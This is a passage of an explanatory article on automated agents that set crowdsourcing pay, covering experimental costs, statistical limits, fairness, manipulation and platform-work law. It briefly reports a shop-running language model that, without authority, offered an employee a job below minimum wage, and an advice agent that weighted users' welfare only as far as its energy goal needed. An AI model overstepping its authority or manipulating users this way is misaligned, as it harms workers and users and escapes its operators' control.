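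The experts lost few workers because they paid well. Under stepwise pay, they paid about 24 cents per milestone, while NBA paid about 3 cents. NBA recruited more than three times as many people for each finished task, but its offers were so low that it still spent less overall.

RPBA's raises mostly failed here too. Across the two milestone games, RPBA and the experts made a better offer to 110 workers who had refused one. Of these, 25 accepted a later offer and only four finished the whole task. Azaria and colleagues concluded that bargaining was mostly fruitless. This is weaker evidence than the 60-person test, however, because there was no comparison group. People who refuse an offer may want more money than most, and some of the 110 would have turned down the higher sum even if it had come first.

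Upfront pay cost less than stepwise pay with both agents, by 15% for NBA and 36% for RPBA. The researchers had expected this because they thought workers would ask for less once the requester had committed to the later payments. But the experts' cost rose by 9%, and the researchers did not know why. With four experts and eight completions each, the increase may be due to chance.

They also suggested that the experts offered so much because of the sunk cost effect, the tendency to keep spending on something because one has already spent money on it, and because people prefer not to fail. Sunk costs could help explain generous raises, but not generous opening offers. A dislike of failing fits the opening offers better, and so does ignorance of how little people would accept, since the experts did not have NBA's data.

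### How much the comparison can support

NBA's advantage over the experts was statistically significant when the researchers combined the three games (p < 0.05). But the experts' 32 completions in each game came from only four policies, and those policies differed a good deal. Four other requesters might have done noticeably better or worse, so the result is better evidence about these four people than about human experts in general.

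The comparison also leaves out the cost of NBA's trial offers, which was at least $45 for recruitment alone. NBA saved about $21 relative to the experts over its 75 completions. It would have needed about 53 completions of each version of the game to recover the $45.

A bigger concern is the recruitment cost, which the researchers chose. NBA used many more workers than the experts did, so its advantage shrinks as recruiting becomes more expensive. With the same offers and responses, the experts would have been cheaper than NBA once each recruit cost more than about 26 cents under stepwise pay, 45 cents for the single task, or 52 cents under upfront pay. NBA's formula would actually produce higher offers at those recruitment costs. Still, a requester with a limited pool of workers would have good reason to behave more like the experts.

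All the evidence comes from one kind of short puzzle, and every worker had 11 cents whether or not they accepted the agent's offer. Workers who would earn nothing by refusing might be less willing to refuse.

Azaria and colleagues also measured how well each agent predicted workers' responses in the single-task game. They used the mean squared error, which is the average squared gap between the predicted chance of acceptance and the actual response, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better. NBA scored 0.18. RPBA scored 0.46, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by predicting a 50% chance every time.

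The researchers took this as evidence that trial offers show what workers will accept much more accurately than a Vickrey auction does. That is plausible, but the auction may not account for all of the error. RPBA made 46 offers in this game, 16 of them after a refusal. If the score includes those 16, part of the error comes from the assumption that a refusal changes nothing, and perfect auction data would not have removed that part.

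The least settled result is how RPBA compares with the experts. In the 2012 data, the average cost over the three games was 116 cents for NBA, 144 for the experts and 178 for RPBA. But according to the abstract of the journal version, *Automated agents for reward determination for human work in crowdsourcing applications*, both agents outperformed the experts' strategies. In the 2012 data, RPBA already cost less than the experts in the single task and slightly less under upfront pay, but it cost 62% more under stepwise pay. With the other results unchanged, its stepwise cost would have to fall from 298 cents to below 198 for it to beat the experts on average. NBA's lead over the experts appears in both versions.

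## Ethical questions about agents that optimise against workers

Both agents minimise the cost per completed task. Pay counts as an expense, and a worker's welfare counts only if it affects how likely they are to accept an offer or finish the task. Azaria and colleagues did not discuss the ethics of this choice in their 2012 paper. They ended the paper by recommending their approach for "designing self-interested agents that interact successfully with people in other domains".

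### Kraus on fairness and social welfare

Kraus (2018) addressed the general question in a tribute to the psychologist Michele Gelfand, who had helped her build an agent that negotiates with people from different cultures. Gelfand wanted the agent to be cooperative, because people break agreements they find unfair. Kraus thought it should maximise its expected utility, which is the average value of the outcomes to the agent, weighted by their likelihood. She argued that if unfairness made people break agreements, fairness "should be part of the utility function".

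Under this approach, the agent treats people fairly to the extent that unfairness would hurt its results. Workers in the Task Completion Game can do very little to hurt those results, because the supply of workers is unlimited, a replacement costs 20 cents, and the agent may never deal with the same person again. Workers have more power in the milestone games, where quitting late wastes what the requester has already spent on them.

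In her survey of agents that deal with people, Kraus discussed NegoChat, which negotiates job terms by chat. It got better terms for itself than an earlier agent, in less time, but people scored higher on average against the earlier agent. She wrote that this "should not be seen as a fault", because the goal was to maximise the agent's own score, and added that future agents may try to maximise social welfare, the combined benefit to everyone involved. An agent's gains need not come at the other side's expense. The survey also reports that when her improved agent for the fishing dispute took part, the two sides' combined score was higher than when two people negotiated.

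In the 2017 Strachey Lecture, recorded by the University of Oxford, Kraus described the aim of a negotiating agent as getting the best result "from our point of view". But she also invited young people to practise salary negotiations with the agent, so the same methods can help people looking for work.

The tribute mentions that one of her graduate students had recently built an agent that weighs social welfare as well as its own utility, and that she cited her discussions with Gelfand to justify it. She doesn't name the agent, but the description fits HerbT+, which Stern, Kraus and Sarne (2022), in *A Negotiating Strategy for a Hybrid Goal Function in Multilateral Negotiation*, designed to maximise:

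(1 − β) × own utility + β × average utility of all parties

The user sets β from 0, for a selfish agent, to 1, for one that counts everybody equally. One example is a charity that gives jobs to people in poverty and wants its employees to do well. HerbT+ has no direct measure of what other parties gain from a deal, so it estimates this from how likely they are to accept.

NBA could do the same with its acceptance curve. Suppose reservation prices are fixed and spread evenly between 0 and 1, and C is the combined cost of recruiting a worker and making an offer. NBA then chooses the offer x that minimises the requester's expected cost per completed task, C/x + x, which gives x = √C. Workers who accept have an average reservation price of x/2, so they gain x/2 on average. Counting that gain equally with the requester's costs means minimising C/x + x/2 instead, which gives an offer of √(2C).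 This raises pay by 41% but raises the requester's cost per completed task by only 6%.

This calculation treats a worker's reservation price as the true cost of doing the job. Someone who urgently needs money may accept very little, so a poor offer would count as a large gain.

More recently, Kraus argued in a January lecture that large language models should not make decisions unsupervised, as reported in IAS@NTU's *Should Children Learn to Read and Write* (2026). She presented evidence that nearly all the models she compared overestimate salaries for AI jobs relative to similar jobs in other fields. She also described "selective automation", in which people follow the AI's recommendation if its confidence in its first choice is much higher than in its second. Otherwise, they see its confidence in each option and decide for themselves.

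A person could review the single price NBA sets for all workers, though nobody could review thousands of separate offers worth a few cents each. In the single-task experiment, a first offer of 12 cents would have cost the requester about as much per completed task as NBA's offer of 8 cents, so a manager who saw those figures could have raised pay by half at almost no extra cost.

### Fair pay and what it would cost

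The 2012 paper does not report how long the puzzles took, so nobody can compute an hourly wage from it. NBA's 8 cents would have matched the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour only if a worker finished in about 40 seconds. At $1.38 an hour, the median reservation wage that Horton and Chilton estimated for Mechanical Turk, 8 cents would have paid for about three and a half minutes. Workers also spent time on practice puzzles, for which they received only the 11 cents for taking part.

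The paper's data allow an estimate of what better pay would have cost the requester. One expert made a single offer of 22 cents, nearly three times NBA's. A completed task cost the requester 49.0 cents under that policy and 42.6 under NBA's, a difference of 15%. The worker received 14 cents more, but the requester's cost rose by less than half of that because fewer people refused. The expert's figure is based on only eight completed tasks. One more refusal would have made the difference 22%, and one fewer would have made it 8%.

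The contrast is greater with five milestones and stepwise pay, where the experts paid workers about eight times as much per milestone as NBA did, but their total cost was only 12% higher.

Paying workers generously added little to the total cost because the researchers had made workers expensive to replace. If recruiting a worker and making an offer had together cost 5 cents instead of 24, the same responses would have made the 22-cent policy 82% more expensive than NBA's. A requester who can replace workers almost for free therefore saves much more by paying badly.

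A pay floor is easy to add to NBA. The agent minimises the same cost formula but chooses only from offers that are at least the minimum hourly wage multiplied by the task's length in hours. For a two-minute task at $7.25 an hour, the floor is about 24 cents. If the workers in the experiment had accepted 24 cents as often as they accepted 22, a completed task would have cost about 51 cents.

For RPBA, the floor removes the lowest offers from the sequence. In the invented example used earlier to compare the agents, a floor of 20 cents changes the best plan from offers of 10, 20 and 40 cents to offers of 20 and 40, and raises the cost from 45.8 cents to 48.8. Either agent would need a good estimate of how long the task takes. If it used the average time, slower workers would still earn less than the minimum.

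A common objection to minimum wages is that they lead employers to hire fewer people. In the Task Completion Game, the number of tasks to be completed is fixed, so a minimum would reduce paid work only if the requester decided the whole job was no longer worth doing or could not afford all the tasks at the higher pay.

Without a lower limit on pay, an agent may offer less than the law allows. Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) describes a language model that ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. After an employee reported shoplifting, the model, which had no authority to hire anyone, offered the employee a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage.

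Qiu, Squicciarini and Hanrahan (2019), in *Incentivizing Distributive Fairness for Crowdsourcing Workers*, treat pay as fairer when it varies less between workers. In their model, pay rises with the share of a worker's tasks that the requester approves, and reaches the full amount once that share is high enough. The platform publicly rates requesters on how readily they approve work, using the rating formula that makes pay most equal. Requesters want good ratings to attract workers. In simulations, requesters paid workers more equally under this system than in the existing market.

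NBA would do very well on this measure, because everybody who completes the single task earns the same 8 cents. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that equal pay can mean treating everyone equally badly. They expect the ratings to help, since requesters who pay little should get low ratings.

Silberman, in *What's Fair?*, describes a paid task that asked Mechanical Turk workers to propose a "bill of rights" for themselves. Of the 67 who let the researchers publish their answers, 35 objected to unfair or arbitrary rejection of their work and 26 to slow payment. Only 14 asked for a minimum wage or fairer pay in general. The site let requesters refuse to pay for submitted work that did not satisfy them. These respondents were not a representative sample, but their answers suggest that low pay was one of several complaints.

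The Task Completion Game avoids the most common ethical question about agents that optimise against workers, because everyone who accepts an offer and does the work is paid. In the milestone games, this includes people who quit before they have produced anything the requester can use.

Silberman and his colleague Lilly Irani responded to the complaints by building Turkopticon, a browser add-on that let workers rate requesters separately on how well they paid for the time a task took and how fairly they approved work. If enough workers used such ratings, requesters that paid badly would have their offers refused more often. NBA's acceptance curve would then reflect the penalty for unfairness, as Kraus thought an agent's utility function should.

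### Whether the offers manipulate workers

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) identify four features that definitions of manipulation draw on: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They were mainly concerned with systems whose designers do not intend manipulation, but the features are useful here too.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so improves its results. Both pay-setting agents have this incentive because their costs depend on which offers workers accept. Any employer has it too, and Carroll and colleagues point out that an incentive alone does not amount to manipulation.

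Intent here means that the system plans how its behaviour will affect its objective, which does not require consciousness. It is easy to establish in NBA, which explicitly predicts how many people will accept each offer and then chooses the cheapest. Establishing it in a language model is hard because researchers cannot easily inspect what the model predicts about the world.

Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to influence them. Workers could see the task and the pay, but they did not know how the agent had chosen the sum or whether refusing would bring a better offer. RPBA's savings depend on this secrecy, because workers who knew the sequence of offers could wait for the highest one. NBA, by contrast, could tell workers that its first offer is final without weakening its strategy.

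Whether workers are harmed depends on what their outcome is compared with. Carroll and colleagues cite a definition by which an action harms someone who would have been better off without it. A worker who freely accepts 8 cents is presumably better off than with no offer, but worse off than with 22 cents.

A low first offer can also leave workers worse off through the bargaining effect. In the 60-person test, opening at 1 cent probably led about ten people to miss out on a job they would have taken for 4 cents, and the requester lost their work. NBA gains by avoiding this reaction rather than by exploiting a psychological tendency.

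NBA looks worse on other accounts of manipulation. In Rathenau Instituut's *AI and manipulation*, the philosopher Michael Klenk describes manipulation as a kind of negligence, in which one party wants a certain result and takes no care over how it influences the other. The policy analyst Tjerk Timan emphasises one side taking advantage of knowledge that the other lacks. NBA has no term for the worker's interests, and it has data on what hundreds of other people would accept. But a shop that sets prices from sales data has a similar advantage over its customers. An offer of money also openly gives the worker a reason to do the task, which they can weigh for themselves. The case for calling NBA manipulative is weak, although its offers may still be unfair.

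Another of Kraus's agents raises the problem more sharply, even though it considers the user's interests. In *Strategic Advice Provision in Repeated Human-Agent Interactions*, Azaria, Gal and colleagues built SAP, an agent that recommends settings for a car's climate control. SAP was meant to save energy, while the driver also wanted comfort. It chose advice using a weighted sum of both sides' interests, but it used simulations to find the weights that would save the most energy over time. It considered the driver's interests because advice that ignored them would have lost the driver's trust.

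In an experiment with 272 people, SAP cut average energy use to 4.0 units, compared with 5.2 when people received no advice. The users' own scores fell by about 10%, from 12.3 to 11.0. But they followed its exact advice 34.5% of the time, almost as often as people followed advice designed purely for their benefit (36.7%). The researchers warned that adjusting the weights to how often a particular user accepts advice might make that user "feel manipulated". Including people's welfare in an agent's formula does not guarantee that they benefit, because the agent may give their welfare only as much weight as its own goal requires.

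### Different pay for the same work

*On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (2023), by the legal scholar Veena Dubal, criticises companies that use changing formulas and detailed data about each worker's behaviour, location and market conditions to pay people different hourly wages for broadly similar work. Her argument draws on years of research among ride-hailing drivers in California, who could not predict what they would earn or tell why somebody else had earned more. Some compared the work to gambling. Dubal argues that the practice breaks with long-held ideas of fair pay, including equal pay for equal work. She proposes banning it and argues that telling workers how the system operates would not be enough.

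NBA does little of what she describes. In the single-task game, it offered everyone 8 cents and used no information about individuals. Its price could change as it learned from new responses, so people hired on different days might earn different amounts, but a worker's own history would not affect their offer.

RPBA is closer to her target, because it can pay two people different sums for identical puzzles. It learns about each worker from their refusals, so it doesn't need personal data. Anyone could get a higher offer by refusing the first, but a worker who needs the money too much to risk losing the job accepts at once and earns the least.

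Such differences can bring more people into work, which gives economists a reason to defend them. In the invented example, a single offer of 20 cents excludes the one-fifth of workers who want 40 cents. With RPBA's three-step sequence, the requester hires them too and spends less. Pay that varies over time can similarly attract workers when a deadline is close.

In the same example, workers who would accept 10 cents lose out under RPBA. The single offer pays them 20 cents, while RPBA's sequence of offers pays everyone the least they would accept, so the requester captures the whole benefit of the exchange. The effect in practice depends on the offers. In the actual single-task experiment, RPBA paid workers unequally but averaged 12.5 cents, compared with 8 cents for NBA.

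Using personal data to set pay would make the issue more serious. The delivery-pricing method by Çınar, Archetti and colleagues bases its personal offers on features of the trip, which gives drivers a reason why their offers differ. A system that inferred how badly a driver needed money could offer that driver less for the same trip.

### The law on automated pay

The main European law is the Platform Work Directive, which EU countries had to write into national law by 2 December 2026. It covers companies that organise work through apps and websites, including work done entirely online. Fisher Phillips' *New EU Platform Work Directive Impacts Freelancers and Gig Economy* explains that where a platform appears to direct and control the work, the law presumes the worker is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Employees generally have a right to a minimum wage, so this presumption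 could matter more for low pay than any rule about algorithms.

The Directive also regulates automated decisions, including those that set the price of individual assignments. Platforms must tell workers that they use automated systems to make these decisions and disclose the main factors behind them. Workers can ask for an explanation, and a platform that refuses to pay for completed work must give written reasons. Platforms may not process data about a worker's emotional or psychological state. The rules do not require platforms to pay everyone the same.

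National laws were slow to follow. Germany was still drafting its legislation in May, according to DLA Piper's *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)* (2026), and Hungary had not begun, according to CMS's *From gig to guarantee*. The delay matters because a directive generally binds private companies only through national law.

Even where these rules are in force, they might not cover an agent like NBA, because they place duties on the platform, and Azaria and colleagues designed their agents for the requester, who is the platform's customer. A platform that set prices with the same method would have to disclose it.

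Some US state legislators have proposed going further than disclosure. A 2025 Colorado bill, HB25-1264, would have prohibited companies from using surveillance data about individuals to set their wages automatically, but it did not pass that year. Such a ban would not affect NBA's single price, because the agent calculates it from a whole group's responses.
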